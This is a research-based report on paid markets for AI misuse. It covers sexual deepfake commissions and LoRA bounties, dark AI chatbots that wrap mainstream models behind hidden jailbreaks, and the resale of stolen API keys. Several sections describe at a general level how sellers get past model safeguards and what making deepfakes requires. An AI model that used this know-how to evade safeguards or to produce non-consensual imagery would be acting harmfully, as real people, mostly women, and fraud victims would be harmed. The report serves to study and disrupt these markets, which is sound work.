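# How markets for commissioned AI misuse are organised, priced and disrupted

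## What is being sold when someone commissions AI misuse?

Commissioned misuse is a harmful use of artificial intelligence (AI) that a buyer pays another person or service to carry out or make possible. The buyer may want a fake nude of a named person, a cloned voice for a telephone fraud, a chatbot that drafts phishing emails, or a login to somebody else's AI account. The trade is a branch of crime-as-a-service, in which sellers commit crimes for buyers who lack the skill, or supply them with ready-made tools. Sellers of AI misuse took most of their business practices from older illegal services, such as websites that rent out cyberattacks by the month, which researchers have had far longer to study.

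### One order, from request to delivery

A buyer might commission a sexual deepfake, such as a video in which software has put a well-known actress's face on another woman's body. Until May 2025, the most prominent place to order one was MrDeepFakes, a website with a public gallery of such videos and a forum. In *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, Han, Li and colleagues (2024) gathered 830 paid requests from that forum in late 2023, which show how an order usually went.

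The buyer opened a thread naming the actress, sometimes with links to usable footage of her. The first reply came after a median of 16 hours and was often little more than a note that the seller had sent a private message. Buyer and seller then discussed price and deadline privately, by direct message, Telegram or email. In posts that did mention money, the average asking price was $87.50. The forum showed little evidence of payments, though many sellers' video pages linked to PayPal, Patreon and similar services or gave a Bitcoin address. One buyer, who had apparently ordered a video of their own partner, posted a positive review. The buyer wrote that the seller had needed only a few photos, sent a sample early on, incorporated the buyer's comments and finished within a week. No moderator intervened, although the site's rules allowed requests only for videos of celebrities.

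Besides a buyer and a seller, the deal needed an AI model, which the seller did not have to build. The forum's members relied on open-source programs and free cloud computing. Sellers of other goods start from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, so its developer cannot switch it off. Or they use a mainstream chatbot with a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse.

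It also needed a venue where strangers could find each other and judge whom to trust. MrDeepFakes gave a "trusted" badge to creators who could describe their method and had at least three videos on the site, a month-old account and no warnings from moderators. In some markets, the venue's operator also holds the money. Under escrow, a third party keeps the buyer's payment until the buyer confirms delivery. A guarantee marketplace is a set of chat channels whose operator vouches for sellers and holds deposits or escrow. Either arrangement lets the operator disappear with other people's funds, which is called an exit scam.

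The venue relied on a host and other companies to keep its website online. It also relied on a payment processor, a company that handles card payments for a seller and can refuse to serve it. Even MrDeepFakes, which sold its own tokens for Bitcoin, used an outside firm to handle those sales. The order also involves the person harmed, whose photographs are the raw material but who has no part in the deal. Of the 1,942 people who appeared most often in the site's videos, 95.3% were women.

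*Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang and colleagues, 2015) traces a longer chain of the same sort. In its example, a spammer who sells counterfeit handbags on Twitter buys fake accounts from a merchant. The merchant pays for rented internet addresses, people to solve the puzzles on sign-up pages, and foreign phone numbers that can receive verification texts. Other firms supply the spammer's web address, hosting, card processing and handbags. The paper calls businesses that take money from victims "profit centers" and those that sell to other criminals "support centers", and argues that support centers cannot survive without profit centers.

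That argument fits only part of commissioned AI misuse. Someone who buys a voice clone for fraud recovers the price by stealing from the victim. Someone who buys a sexual deepfake does so for gratification or, in a few of the threads that Han and colleagues read, to humble the woman, and doesn't need to make money from it. A measure that stops criminals from cashing out may therefore put the fraudster's supplier out of business without affecting the deepfake seller.

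### Four forms of sale

The order above was a one-off commission, in which the buyer pays one price for one job and the seller does new work each time. Civitai, a large American website where people share image-generation models, had a more organised version. Its users could post a "bounty", a public offer of a reward for whoever delivered the requested material. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 bounties from about the first 14 months of the feature. Most did not involve real people, but 323 were for the likeness of an identifiable person.

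A subscription buys use of a service for a period. The standard example is the booter, a website that sells distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a target with traffic to knock it offline. Subscriptions also suit dark AI services, which are chatbots sold to criminals as having no restrictions. These are usually mainstream or open models under a new name. Subscriptions give the seller steady income, but the seller has to stay online to provide what subscribers paid for.

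A buyer of a credit pack pays before choosing what to spend the credits on. MrDeepFakes tokens worked this way, and so does Civitai's currency, Buzz, which costs a dollar per thousand. Credits suit a nudify app (a website, bot or app that turns an ordinary photo of a person into a fake nude) because the first purchase can be very small and the app can charge for every picture after that. They also make it harder to tell what was bought, since a payment company sees that a customer bought credits but may never learn what the customer spent them on.

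The fourth form is the sale of a reusable tool or account. On Civitai the tool is typically a LoRA, a small add-on file that adapts an image model to a subject, such as one person's face. Ghosh and colleagues found that 2,984 of the bounties, about six in ten, were for a LoRA rather than a finished picture. This matters for the person depicted because anyone who has the file can keep making images of them long after the original commission. Many such files are free. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted 2,804 Civitai users who had uploaded models labelled "Celebrity", an average of 12 each. Resold access, meaning use of a mainstream AI model through stolen, shared or fraudulently opened accounts or keys, is less durable because it lasts only until the owner or the developer notices.

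None of the prices below is a confirmed payment. They are what sellers asked.

| Form of sale | Example | Price | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off commission | A custom video on MrDeepFakes | $87.50 on average, advertised | Han and colleagues |
| Subscription | A month's unlimited use of a booter | About $20, advertised | Vu and colleagues |
| Credit pack | 100 MrDeepFakes tokens | $1.99 in Bitcoin, list price | Han and colleagues |
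| Reusable account | 1,000 fake Google accounts, mid-2010s | $100–500, advertised | Thomas and colleagues |

### Where the business model came from

Websites use CAPTCHAs, small puzzles that people can solve and programs supposedly cannot, to keep out automated sign-ups. By 2010 an industry was solving them for paying customers. In *Re: CAPTCHAs*, Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) described services that resold both solving software and the real-time labour of human workers, and they proposed judging the defence in economic terms. CAPTCHAs added to a determined spammer's costs but no longer kept the spammer out. Thomas and colleagues later found that the main merchants advertised prices of $1 to $2 per thousand solutions. In the same way, an AI model that refuses harmful requests sets a price on getting around its refusals.

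Sellers also offered to break into a particular person's email. For *Hack for Hire* (2019), Mirian, DeBlasio and colleagues posed as buyers and asked 27 English-, Russian- and Chinese-language services to break into accounts the researchers had set up. Only five of the 27 managed an attack, and many of the others were cheating their customers.

Booters introduced monthly subscriptions. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that booters let unskilled people launch denial-of-service attacks from a web page or a chat command, and that typical customers include teenagers who disrupt online school exams or knock rivals out of a video game. Many booter operators started as customers. Operators like to describe their product as a way for customers to test their own servers.

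Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, use the history of hacking to explain why services came to dominate the cybercrime market. Early hackers wrote their own tools. Later ones sold tools to people who could not work them, which created a second market in helping customers install and run them. In time, sellers found it more profitable to keep the tool, run it themselves and charge for access with help included. On this account, crime-as-a-service grew out of customer support, which is still a large part of what it sells. According to *Plug and Prey?* (Van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, 2018), aspiring criminals can outsource the hard parts once specialised suppliers offer capabilities as commodities, which lowers the barrier to entry.

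Some evidence suggests that quality is not buyers' first concern. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026), a study of sellers who disguise malicious software from antivirus scanners, cites earlier research on a similar service for Android apps, which took in an estimated $5,100 to $61,160 over six months even though its disguises were mediocre. On the MrDeepFakes forum, more than half of the threads that Han and colleagues collected (4,666 of 8,198) were in a section on how to make deepfakes, where members gave detailed instruction for free. The people who posted 830 paid requests on the forum could have learned to make deepfakes themselves, but preferred to pay.

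Some commissions still call for skill. On the same forum, established creators sneered at cheap offers as "cheapfakes", and buyers said they would pay more for videos with awkward camera angles or more than one target. Han and colleagues describe a two-tier market, with custom work at the top that seems to require an expert and quick automated fakes at the bottom. As the software improves, automated tools will probably take over more of the custom work.

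### Choke points and displacement

Long supply chains look fragile, so choke points are attractive targets. A choke point is a supplier or step that many sellers depend on and cannot easily replace. Every seller of fake accounts needs accounts, but accounts are a choke point only if they are also hard to replace. Thomas and colleagues recount how Twitter disabled several million fake accounts before merchants could sell them, but did not change how people signed up, and the merchants had new stock within two weeks. Google targeted something scarcer, the cheap phone numbers that merchants used to pass its verification step. The cost of a Google account rose by 30 to 40%, but the market survived.

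Criminologists use the term "displacement" for the movement of buyers or sellers to another place or method after an intervention. Because of displacement, closing a seller reduces harm only to the extent that its customers don't get the same thing elsewhere or decide they no longer want it. If they all move to another seller, the police or the platform can report a success, but the people shown in the commissioned images are no better off, and may be worse off if the new venue has weaker rules. If the seller supplied reusable files, closing it also doesn't remove the copies that customers already have.

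MrDeepFakes shut down in early May 2025, saying that a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn. This was within a week of the US House of Representatives passing the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which criminalises publishing non-consensual sexual deepfakes. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) followed three other forums for 48 weeks around those events. They used each site's traffic in other kinds of pornography to estimate how much deepfake activity to expect without the closure and the law. Actual activity stayed at or above the estimate on every site, with more new posts and more requests.

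It is harder to say how much of that was displacement. The study counts posts and does not follow individual users between sites. On one of the three forums the rise began before either event, so it had at least one other cause. The law and the closure also came days apart, so no one can separate their effects. But if a large share of the old site's customers had given up, the other forums should at least not have grown. MrDeepFakes was also the best-known venue but not the biggest. Two of the forums that remained after it closed had more posts in the relevant categories than it ever had videos.

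Takedowns in older cybercrime markets have had mixed results. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* cites an eleven-year study of Hack Forums, a large hacking forum, which found that supply and demand for criminal services held steady through major marketplace takedowns. Vu and colleagues found that DDoS attacks fell after police seized dozens of booters (DDoS-for-hire services), but the drop lasted six weeks at most.

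### What the evidence can show

An advertisement shows only that somebody hoped to sell something at a price that perhaps nobody paid, and the goods may not exist. Thomas and colleagues warn that many underground storefronts are scams or wildly overpriced; some merchants asked $20 or more for a thousand CAPTCHA solutions, which others sold for a dollar or two. Requests don't always lead to sales either. Civitai's bounty pages are unusual in recording the outcome, and 14.4% of the bounties expired without an award. Bounties for adult material paid $6.00 on average, but this is a lower bound because some requesters arranged extra payments in the comments.

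Most of what researchers know comes from scraping listings and public threads, which misses whatever happens in private. On MrDeepFakes, nearly everything of commercial interest happened there. Han and colleagues searched 2,863 paid requests and replies for prices and found 58 usable posts. Over 90% of the 707 buyers made a single public request. They may have bought once and left, or found a seller they liked and never needed the forum again.

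Forum archives reach further back. Hughes and colleagues use CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million posts from over 15 years of forum and chat discussion. Researchers can use an archive this large to track how trends come and go, but it contains only what people chose to post where others could read it. Thomas and colleagues point out that cautious criminals avoid forums, as do groups that do everything in-house. Researchers are therefore less likely to see the better organised sellers.

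A leaked database would settle many of these questions, since it can contain the market's own records of who bought what. But according to *Know Your Cybercriminal* (2023), leaks mostly concern markets that no longer operate, often because of the leak. Live markets have become harder to observe as their operators block automated data collection and vet new members.

Only a test purchase shows what a customer receives. Without one, the 27 account hijackers would all have looked like working businesses. But test purchases are few, reach only sellers who will deal with a stranger, and help fund those sellers. Han and colleagues considered buying MrDeepFakes tokens to trace the site's income but decided against it because the purchase would have added to that income. Ordering sexual images of real people is even harder to justify ethically, because the order could cause the harm being studied.

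Web traffic gives a noisy sense of scale. After the booter seizures, Vu and colleagues logged every visit to the seized addresses and discarded about 31% of the sessions as bots. They also compared their log with estimates from Similarweb, a company that sells traffic figures. The estimates were too low but rose and fell with the logged traffic (a correlation of 0.81), so they track trends fairly well but are a poor guide to totals. Even accurate traffic figures would not show the number of customers, because a visitor may instead be a victim, a journalist or somebody curious.

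Payment traces come closer to proving that money changed hands. Han and colleagues collected 292 Bitcoin addresses from video pages on MrDeepFakes and found that a fifth had received at least $1,000 since their owners joined the site. They could not tell which payments were related to deepfakes, and chose not to estimate revenue from them.

Security companies and AI developers can see things that outsiders can't, such as the activity inside a misused account. Hughes and colleagues treat security companies' reports more as illustrations than as data, because a firm that sells protection has an incentive to present a small experiment as a major trend. Neither group generally publishes its underlying data, so nobody else can check their counts.

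Nobody has a reliable figure for the whole trade. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from over 100 experts, concludes that individual cases of AI-enabled fraud, extortion and sexual imagery are well documented, but systematic data on their prevalence and severity are limited. Most of the evidence comes from databases of reported incidents. Reports have risen since 2021, but part of the rise may be due to greater attention, and victims of fraud and abuse often stay silent out of embarrassment or fear of further harm. One of the few figures obtained by asking the public directly comes from a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. Few of those people would know whether the person responsible had made the images or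 paid for them.

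## Who sells jailbroken chatbots and stolen access to AI models?

Sellers began advertising chatbots for criminals within five months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic count of these dark AI services in *Malla*. They searched nine underground marketplaces and forums with 145 keywords about language models and collected 13,353 listings up to October 2023. After filtering the listings with GPT-4 and checking its selections by hand, they found only 25 for dark AI services, covering 14 services from 11 vendors. The earliest dated from April 2023, and ten of the 14 services launched that July or August.

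The paper's headline figure of 212 also includes 198 free chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two ordinary websites where users publish chatbots built on other companies' models. The researchers used a generous test, sending each candidate their malicious requests three times and counting it if it gave even one usable answer. Still, anyone charging for a dark AI service in 2023 was competing with free ones that had plenty of users. The chatbots that passed on FlowGPT averaged about 10,600 uses each, against about 3,800 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary ones.

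### How a seller wraps someone else's model

OpenAI and other developers let outside software send requests to their models through an application programming interface (API). Each request includes a key, a kind of password that identifies the account to bill. A dark AI service can be little more than a web page in front of this interface. When the customer types a request, the seller's software adds a jailbreak that the customer never sees and sends both to the developer's model. The web page then shows the model's answer under the seller's brand.

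Some sellers did not need a jailbreak. Evil-GPT and WolfGPT passed requests straight to Davinci-003 and Davinci-002, older OpenAI models that Lin and colleagues class as "uncensored" because nothing filtered their answers. Another service used an open-weight model that someone else had already released in an uncensored version.

The researchers had to work out which model each service used. Two sellers supplied source code that named the model. EscapeGPT's web traffic mentioned a jailbreak setting and GPT-3.5, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT. For three services that remained uncertain, the researchers trained a classifier on 15,114 answers from six candidate models (it reached a precision and recall of 0.87) and used it to find which model each service's answers most resembled. All seven services whose models they identified ran on models that the sellers had not built. Across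 the 212 services and free chatbots, they found only eight models, and GPT-3.5 powered 174 of the 198 free chatbots.

In 2023, sellers advertised prices from $5 to $199 a month. The table covers six of the 14 services, with figures from Lin and colleagues. The fourth column shows how often each service, when asked for malicious code, returned a program that would at least compile.

| Service | Advertised price | Underlying model | Code that compiled | What became of it |
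|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | Davinci-003 | 65% | Stopped when OpenAI retired the model |
| Evil-GPT | $10, one-off | Davinci-003 | 57% | Stopped when OpenAI retired the model |
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 | 67% | Website went offline |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | 22% | Website went offline |
| WolfGPT | $150, one-off | Davinci-002 | 52% | Stopped when OpenAI retired the model |
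| WormGPT | €109 a month | Not identified | Paid for, never delivered | Seller announced its closure |

A wrapper has few running costs apart from the developer's fee for each request. DarkGPT charged about 1.6 cents a message and had to cover OpenAI's fees out of that, unless it was using a stolen key. If DarkGPT was not selling at a loss, and a message cost BadGPT no more than it cost DarkGPT, a BadGPT subscriber could send more than 250 messages a day before the seller lost money. This rough estimate, based on advertised prices, suggests that most of a subscription was margin.

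That margin is hard to protect because anyone else can put up the same web page. EscapeGPT's seller promised better performance than WormGPT at a much lower price, and Evil-GPT's seller advertised it as the best alternative to WormGPT. Lin and colleagues found that free, publicly available jailbreaks could produce results very similar to those of the paid services.

The researchers also point out that dark AI services charge less than traditional malware sellers, one of whom was asking $399 for a worm, twice the price of the most expensive chatbot. This comparison makes the chatbots look like better value than they are, because a subscription only lets the buyer try to write a worm and doesn't provide a finished one.

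The other weakness was dependence on a mainstream developer. In January 2024 OpenAI retired Davinci-002 and Davinci-003, and three of the nine services the researchers had obtained stopped working. Two more stopped when their websites went down, which left four by March 2024. New services were still appearing when the paper was finished in June 2024. Their sellers could enter the market easily, but any who relied on a mainstream developer had no more control over it than earlier sellers had.

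### What customers received

Lin and colleagues tried to obtain the listed services to find out what they actually were, always asking for a free sample first. They got two services as free samples and bought seven. Three other sellers, including WormGPT's, took payment in cryptocurrency and never sent access. Another seller grew suspicious when the researchers asked how well the service worked, and refused to sell.

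WormGPT was the best known of the 14, and the one whose income the researchers estimated. They found two cryptocurrency addresses it used, which received 84 payments worth a total of $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September 2023. According to the paper, the payment amounts were consistent with the seller's prices.

Oddly, the 27 Bitcoin payments averaged about $990, roughly eight times the advertised monthly fee, while the 57 payments in ether, another cryptocurrency, averaged only $27. Some buyers may have paid for much more than a month, but the total gives little idea of how many customers there were. It also doesn't prove that the product worked, because the researchers were among the people who paid and got nothing.

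The researchers tested the nine services they obtained with 31 requests for malicious code, phishing emails and fake websites, each made three times. Results varied widely and had no clear relation to price. EscapeGPT did best on code. Two-thirds of its answers compiled, and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal flagged none of those programs. WolfGPT did best on phishing, and two-thirds of its emails got past a commercial spam filter. Four services produced no readable email that got past the filter. BadGPT cost $120 a month but did worse on all three tasks than EscapeGPT, which cost about half as much, and worse on code and email than Evil-GPT, which cost a one-time $10.

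A program that compiles and evades a scanner may still be useless to an attacker. The researchers asked the services for code to exploit two known flaws in an open-source program, then set up a copy of that program to test it on. Of 50 attempts, 22 compiled and none worked. Many of the 22 only printed a description of the flaw or fetched the web page about it. The services did a little better against a deliberately vulnerable training website, where seven of 39 programs succeeded. They could produce a basic attack of the right general kind but couldn't adapt it to a real target.

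The chatbots' phishing was also less convincing than older phishing. In an online experiment with 83 American adults, participants recognised 78% of the chatbots' phishing emails, compared with 69% of ordinary phishing emails written before GPT-3.5 came out. For websites, the figures were 73% and 58%. Most of the chatbots' emails made urgent demands for account details, which made people suspicious, while the older emails more often invited the reader to phone a number or open an invoice. Participants also mistook more than a third of the harmless emails for phishing, and they couldn't see sender addresses, but both limitations applied equally to the chatbots' work and the older material.

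The researchers also looked for the services' output in real phishing attacks. They compared their samples with 36,343 phishing pages reported since November 2022 and found no close match. The test could detect only near-copies of the pages they had generated, so it is weak evidence of how much criminals were using these services. All of these results also describe 2023 models. A seller who built a service on a 2026 model and got past its safeguards would have a much better product.

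### Why interest in dark AI faded

Hughes and colleagues give the best evidence of what happened next. They searched the CrimeBB forum archive for AI-related words and found 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and 10 December 2025. They later extended the sample to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290. The search terms included words as common as "model" and "prompt", so neither figure is a count of threads about AI crime.

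Software grouped the threads into topics so that the researchers could follow each topic month by month. Two of the researchers closely read 3,203 threads from the first sample, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions. For the 2026 update, they read 575 threads. Their reading deserves more weight than the monthly counts, because the software failed to assign 43.7% of threads to any topic when they checked it against a set of forum boards devoted to AI. They also had a small open-weight model label threads by theme, and it got the specific theme wrong almost every time.

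Until late 2024, developers advertised new dark AI services on most of the major forums, but most threads about them were requests for free access or speculation about the future of hacking. Reviewers generally did not find the services very useful, and Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that any beginner had successfully used one to learn or to build a working tool. Discussion has declined since early 2024. WormGPT received a lot of press coverage, but there were never more than 25 threads about it at any one time. Hughes and colleagues also cite a smaller study of 160 threads, by Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, which also found that few criminals had successfully adopted custom dark AI products.

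In the second quarter of 2024, forum users who said they were the developers of a much-reported criminal chatbot complained about their treatment in the media. They wrote that their product was only an unrestricted ChatGPT, that it ran on GPT-J 6B, a free open-weight model, and that anybody could do as well or better by jailbreaking ChatGPT itself. They had reason to play down what they sold, since they were trying to escape bad publicity. But their description fits what Lin and colleagues found when they examined other services, and critical forum members had been saying the same for some time.

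Customers who wanted an unrestricted chatbot mostly jailbroke mainstream models themselves, though by late 2024 they were complaining that jailbreaks rarely lasted more than a week. Many others didn't need a jailbreak, because most of the coding in a criminal business is ordinary programming, and mainstream chatbots will help with it because the requests don't look criminal. Beginners could already get ready-made attack scripts, free or for sale, and found them more useful than a chatbot's code. They also wanted the company of other hackers, which a chatbot could not offer.

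From January 2026, forum members started using Claude, Anthropic's model, for everyday coding, at about the same time as the legitimate software industry did. They needed cheap accounts from sellers.

### Resold accounts and stolen keys

The trade in accounts is older than that. Threads about reselling OpenAI credit became more common within months of ChatGPT's release, and Hughes and colleagues describe an active market in accounts on the main chatbot platforms, as well as requests for help getting around bans. Many buyers had hit the usage limits on their own accounts and wanted a premium account for less than the list price. The paper gives no prices for these accounts, so the size of the discount is unclear.

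In 2026 the researchers saw a notable increase in obvious scams, most of which offered access to Claude, or upgrades to its "Max" subscription, that the seller did not have. Forum members noticed the increase too. Access is easy to fake because the buyer pays before finding out whether the login works. The scams suggest that demand had moved towards Claude, since fraudsters gain nothing by advertising a product that nobody wants.

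Many people who buy resold access have no criminal purpose. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell discounted access to leading models and often misstate which model the customer is getting. Developers block some countries, including China, for legal and security reasons, and set prices with companies in mind. Researchers and students who cannot get or afford official access therefore go to resellers, even though the developers' terms forbid reselling. This makes the market harder to police than the one for dark AI, where services with "Worm" or "Evil" in their names have hardly any innocent customers. A reseller of ordinary access may have many, and their payments help keep it available to criminals.

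Microsoft has described one criminal reseller. According to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*, Microsoft discovered in late July 2024 that someone was using its customers' API keys to generate illicit content. The keys were for its Azure OpenAI Service, which rents out OpenAI's models, and the thieves had found them exposed on public websites.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group it calls Storm-2139, which it divides into creators, providers and users. Creators wrote tools that got around AI models' safeguards. Providers adapted those tools and supplied them to customers, often in several tiers at different prices. Users then generated images, many of them sexual images of celebrities. Customers also received detailed instructions for producing the forbidden material, so they were partly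 buying technical support.

The economics were better than those of a wrapper like BadGPT because the sellers paid nothing for the model. Every request was billed to the key's owner, or absorbed by Microsoft if it waived the charge. But the sellers needed a steady supply of new keys, because a key stops working as soon as its owner cancels it.

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia, and the court allowed it to seize a website the operation relied on. When the filings became public in January 2025, people on the group's channels speculated about who the defendants were. Some posted the names, personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. Others, apparently members, emailed those lawyers to blame their associates. In February Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two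 people in the United States but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations.

Microsoft presents this reaction as evidence that the lawsuit disrupted the group and deterred its members. The messages do show that some sellers were frightened and had stopped trusting one another, which hurts a business that depends on cooperation between toolmakers and resellers. But Microsoft does not report how many stolen keys were in use before and after the seizure, or where the customers went. According to one of the emails to the lawyers, a single service selling access through stolen keys had more than 3,500 users. If that is even roughly right, the lawsuit left nearly all of the demand in place.

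### The rise in attacks since September 2026

Hughes and colleagues' main advice to industry, policymakers and police is "don't panic". They found no sign that AI had transformed the hacking side of cybercrime by mid-2026. Skilled people used it to save time on coding, but novices gained little. In 2026, threads by people who had finished an AI-assisted project and could not make money from it were common. The researchers also looked for a market in AI agents that run criminal infrastructure, such as booters or networks of hijacked computers, and found none.

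On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, published a blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, warning about "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model carry out an attack with little human help. Their developers meant them for red teaming, in which an organisation has its own defences attacked as a test. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors since September. The agency attributed the lower cost of these attacks largely to the frameworks being easy to get and to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that security companies were also tracking an increase.

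The difference in dates explains most of the apparent contradiction. The Cambridge team's forum data ends on 10 July. On 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months without a comparable rise in attacks. So the increase that the NCSC describes began after the forum data ends, and the Cambridge team's finding for the earlier period may well be correct.

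The two sources also agree on more than their headlines suggest. The NCSC said that attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The speed, persistence and cost of attacks had changed. Hughes and colleagues had allowed for something like this, writing that new criminal markets would probably emerge once legitimate companies got AI agents to work reliably. They also studied a different population, because the open forums they used exclude invitation-only groups. Artex, one of the frameworks the NCSC named, has both criminal and state-sponsored users, according to an FBI warning that Martin cites.

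It is less certain that the forums would have given any warning. The Cambridge team reasoned that if criminals were making real gains from AI, a secondary market in guides and services would appear where researchers could see it. But someone who uses a widely available framework with resold access has little reason to ask for a guide or hire a specialist. That person might post only a request for a cheap account, just like people who had reached their message limit. Account sellers could therefore begin supplying serious attackers without any visible change in the trade.

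Martin's report gives no figures for the rise it describes, or for how many attackers used resold access and how many used open models, so it is unclear how much resold access matters to them. Closing the resellers would do little to slow an attacker who can run an open-weight model instead.

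## How are sexual deepfakes of real people ordered and priced?

Most people who make sexual deepfakes don't need stolen accounts, because they run open-weight models. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 24,105 AI-generated sexual images and videos from a 4chan request board over 41 days in early 2026. They used a commercial detector to identify the probable source model, which was Stable Diffusion or its successor SDXL for 42.4% of the fully synthetic images and Wan for 66.5% of the videos. All three models are free to download.

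Buyers are therefore paying for things like a maker's skill or the convenience of not having to install anything, rather than for the model. The five main ways to get a fake are to commission a video on a specialist forum, post a bounty, hire a freelancer, buy credits on a nudify app, and ask strangers to make one for free.

### What a custom video cost

Commissioning a deepfake through MrDeepFakes was relatively expensive. Han and colleagues calculated an average price of $87.50 from 58 posts, some by buyers making offers and some by sellers. Prices ranged from $1 to $1,500. About a third were $100 or more, and one in eight was at least $200.

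The lowest and highest prices are both unusual. The $1 offer was for a one-minute video within half an hour, and the seller excluded a type of scene that the software handles badly because it hides part of the face. The $1,500 figure came from a moderator advising a buyer who wanted a film scene. The moderator thought AI could not produce it and suggested paying a film or television effects specialist $500 to $1,500 for at least two weeks of manual work. If the average includes the $1,500 figure, the other 57 prices averaged only about $63.

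Price was only weakly related to length in the 31 posts that gave a video's length. The correlation was 0.29, so length accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in price. Much of the work comes before the video is made. The forum's experts recommended 3,000 to 15,000 pictures of the target's face from many angles, which the maker then had to clean and align. Buyers who supplied their own collection, which members called a "faceset", could pay less. Of the 263 requests that the researchers read closely, 31 offered the maker source material.

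Some buyers said they would pay more for a male target because few people had made facesets of men. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that DeepNude, an undressing app from 2019, could not produce images of men because its training data contained only images of women.

Moderators also tried to keep prices up. One, who sold deepfakes and so stood to gain from higher prices, warned buyers that nobody could deliver quality for $10 to $50. Competition may also have been weaker than the number of sellers suggests. About 228 people replied to requests, but one of them replied to 531, more than two-fifths of all paid and free requests on the forum.

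### Whom buyers asked for, and why

Nearly a quarter of the 263 requests referred openly to the buyer's sexual pleasure. A few buyers wanted to humble or punish the woman. Another 7% of requests were presented as a favour to the community, usually because the site had no videos of the woman yet, and ten requests treated the maker as an artist. Some of this language was probably bargaining, since one buyer who spoke of commissioning a "masterpiece" added that they couldn't afford an extravagant price.

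*Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a report by ISD, a think tank that studies online extremism and abuse, puts more emphasis on power. It concludes that control over women is a more fundamental motive for requests than sexual gratification, and that people often post the results publicly to humiliate the target. This difference in emphasis may come from the venues studied, since most MrDeepFakes buyers wanted deepfakes of famous women they had never met.

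Motive affects what a buyer will pay. Someone who wants a convincing video has a reason to hire an expert, but a fake can humiliate a person without fooling anybody. Earlier research cited by Han and colleagues found that the harm to the person depicted does not depend on how realistic the fake is, so the cheapest services can do as much damage as the most expensive.

MrDeepFakes claimed to limit the damage by allowing deepfakes only of celebrities, whom it defined as people with at least 200,000 followers on TikTok or 100,000 on another large platform. Researchers looked up the 1,942 people who appeared most often in its videos and found that 271 (14%) fell well short of the threshold, including 29 with no online presence. Two users had posted more than 300 videos of 38 Guatemalan newsreaders, most of whom had few followers or none.

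The rule was no stricter for commissions. In eight of the sampled requests, buyers said outright that the target was not a celebrity. Verified sellers answered both the buyer who ordered a video of their own partner and another who wanted one of a girl they "liked". A moderator did step in when a buyer asked for a deepfake of themselves, warning that some makers would want proof of identity and that nothing would stop the maker from publishing the video.

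Even so, private individuals were a small part of the forum's paid trade. They were the subject of most requests on the 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied, where 12,615 of 16,876 requests (75%) were for people whom the researchers' software did not recognise as celebrities. Not all of these people were classmates or colleagues of the requester, and the software could not tell an acquaintance from a stranger whose photograph the requester had found online. The software was right 88% of the time in a test, but the difference between the forum and the board is too large for classification errors to explain.

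Technology partly explains who is targeted. A maker who needs thousands of photographs has to choose someone who appears widely online. Newer models can produce a fake nude image or video of a person from a single picture, so anyone with a social media profile can be targeted.

### Buying a tool instead of a picture

Civitai's bounties cost far less than a MrDeepFakes commission. Ghosh and colleagues calculated an average of $6.00 for adult material and $5.30 for everything else. Neither average is limited to requests for real people, so they do not show what people offered for the 323 requests of that kind.

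The rewards add up to about $27,300. The figures are consistent only if that total includes bounties that nobody won, so makers received less than this through the site, though some collected extra payments privately. This is very little money for several thousand jobs over 15 months, so most makers must have been working for practice, reputation or fun.

Most bounties asked for a LoRA add-on file rather than a finished picture. A general image model can produce a picture of a naked woman, but usually not of a particular woman, so the maker trains a LoRA on photographs of her, of which 20 can be enough. The buyer loads the file alongside the general model and can then generate pictures of her in as many scenes as they describe.

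One LoRA commission can replace many orders for single pictures. If a buyer pays $6 for a LoRA and makes 100 images with it, each image costs six cents, plus electricity or computer rental. Ordering 100 separate pictures at $6 each would cost $600. After 1,000 images, the LoRA's cost per image falls below one cent. The buyer also no longer needs the maker, who might have refused a more extreme request or asked who the woman was.

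A maker can usually sell a LoRA only once, because the first customer can give it to everyone else. Yet a $6 reward was normal, which again suggests that few makers did it for the money. The number of sales is almost no guide to the harm done to the woman depicted, since one cheap bounty can supply any number of users. Cui and colleagues found 864 LoRAs for making sexual images of specific people, nearly all of them famous women, circulating on the 4chan board they studied. Users there also shared sexual models through one archive, and 63% of these had disappeared from their original host at least once but could still be downloaded.

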